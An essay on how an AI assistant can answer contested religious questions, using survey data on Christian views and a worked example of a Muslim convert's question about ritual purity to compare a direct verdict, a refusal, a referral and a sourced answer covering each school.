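It isn't obvious whose preference should count. Pastors know more about how people misread the Bible and what happens when they do, but they also have an interest in the result, since an assistant that won't give a verdict leaves the verdict to them. Churchgoers will use the answer and live with it, but some of those who want the best interpretation named may not realise that their own church and a neighbouring one would name different ones. At least 9% of practising Christians must also hold two views that are in tension, since 83% are concerned that AI will misinterpret scripture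 and 26% want it to name the best interpretation.

A developer can accommodate both groups. Someone who has read the main interpretations can still get a definite answer by asking which one most scholars favour or which one Baptists hold, but someone who has read only one may not know that there are others to ask about. This favours listing the main interpretations by default, as the pastors chose, and offering a single answer as an option, as the churchgoers chose, with the assistant stating whose standard it used. A list would be a poor default for beliefs that the churches share, because it could suggest a dispute that doesn't exist.

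### A convert's question

Suppose a man converted to Islam six months ago and lives three hours from the nearest mosque. After he washes for prayer, his wife hands him a cup of tea and their fingers touch. He asks an assistant whether he has to wash again.

The four Sunni schools disagree about whether a man breaks his state of ritual purity when his skin touches his wife's. The Shafi'i school holds that he does, and the Hanafi school that he doesn't. The Maliki and Hanbali schools generally say it depends on whether the touch involved desire or pleasure. Much of the dispute is over the phrase "or you have touched women" in verses 4:43 and 5:6 of the Quran, which the Shafi'is take literally and the Hanafis take as a polite expression for intercourse. The table compares four ways of answering the man's question.

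| Answer | What he can do before the next prayer | What a teacher could check later | Does it lead him to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, you don't" | Pray, following one school without knowing it | Only the verdict | No |
| A refusal | Guess, or ask another chatbot | Nothing | Only if he thinks of it himself |
| "Consult a local scholar" | Guess, since there isn't one | Nothing | In theory |
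| Sources, the disagreement and whom to ask | Choose, knowing what the schools say | Each ruling and each source | Yes, if he wants |

A direct "no" is quick, and in this case one school supports it. But if he later joins a Shafi'i congregation, he will learn that by its rules many of his prayers didn't count. If the assistant says "yes", he may wash a dozen times a day and conclude that Islam regards his wife as unclean, which no school teaches. Refusing to answer avoids both mistakes, but he still has a prayer to say and doesn't know what to do. If he has no scholar nearby, a bare referral helps him no more than a refusal, though it looks more responsible.

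For the fullest answer, the assistant should first tell him that washing again satisfies all four schools, so he can do that today if he wants to be certain. It would then give each school's ruling, cite the two verses, and explain that the schools disagree over what "touched" means. Finally, it would suggest calling the mosque in the nearest city or joining an online class for converts, and asking which school the teacher follows. If he has kept his conversion secret, he can ignore that suggestion and still pray.

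A widow whose guardian refuses his consent can't satisfy all four schools and still marry the man she has chosen, so she needs an interpreter much more than the convert does. But a teacher could help the convert too. After a few minutes' conversation, the teacher might realise that he is washing repeatedly out of anxiety, and tell him to follow the easier ruling and stop worrying. The assistant could give the same advice, but only if the convert thought to mention how often he washes.

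The longer answer is harder for a beginner, who may skim it, and it contains more claims that could be wrong. Models sometimes attribute a ruling to the wrong school. But if this one has mixed up the Maliki and Hanafi positions, a teacher who reads the answer can see the mistake and correct it. If the answer had just been "no", neither the teacher nor the beginner would have known which school's ruling to check.
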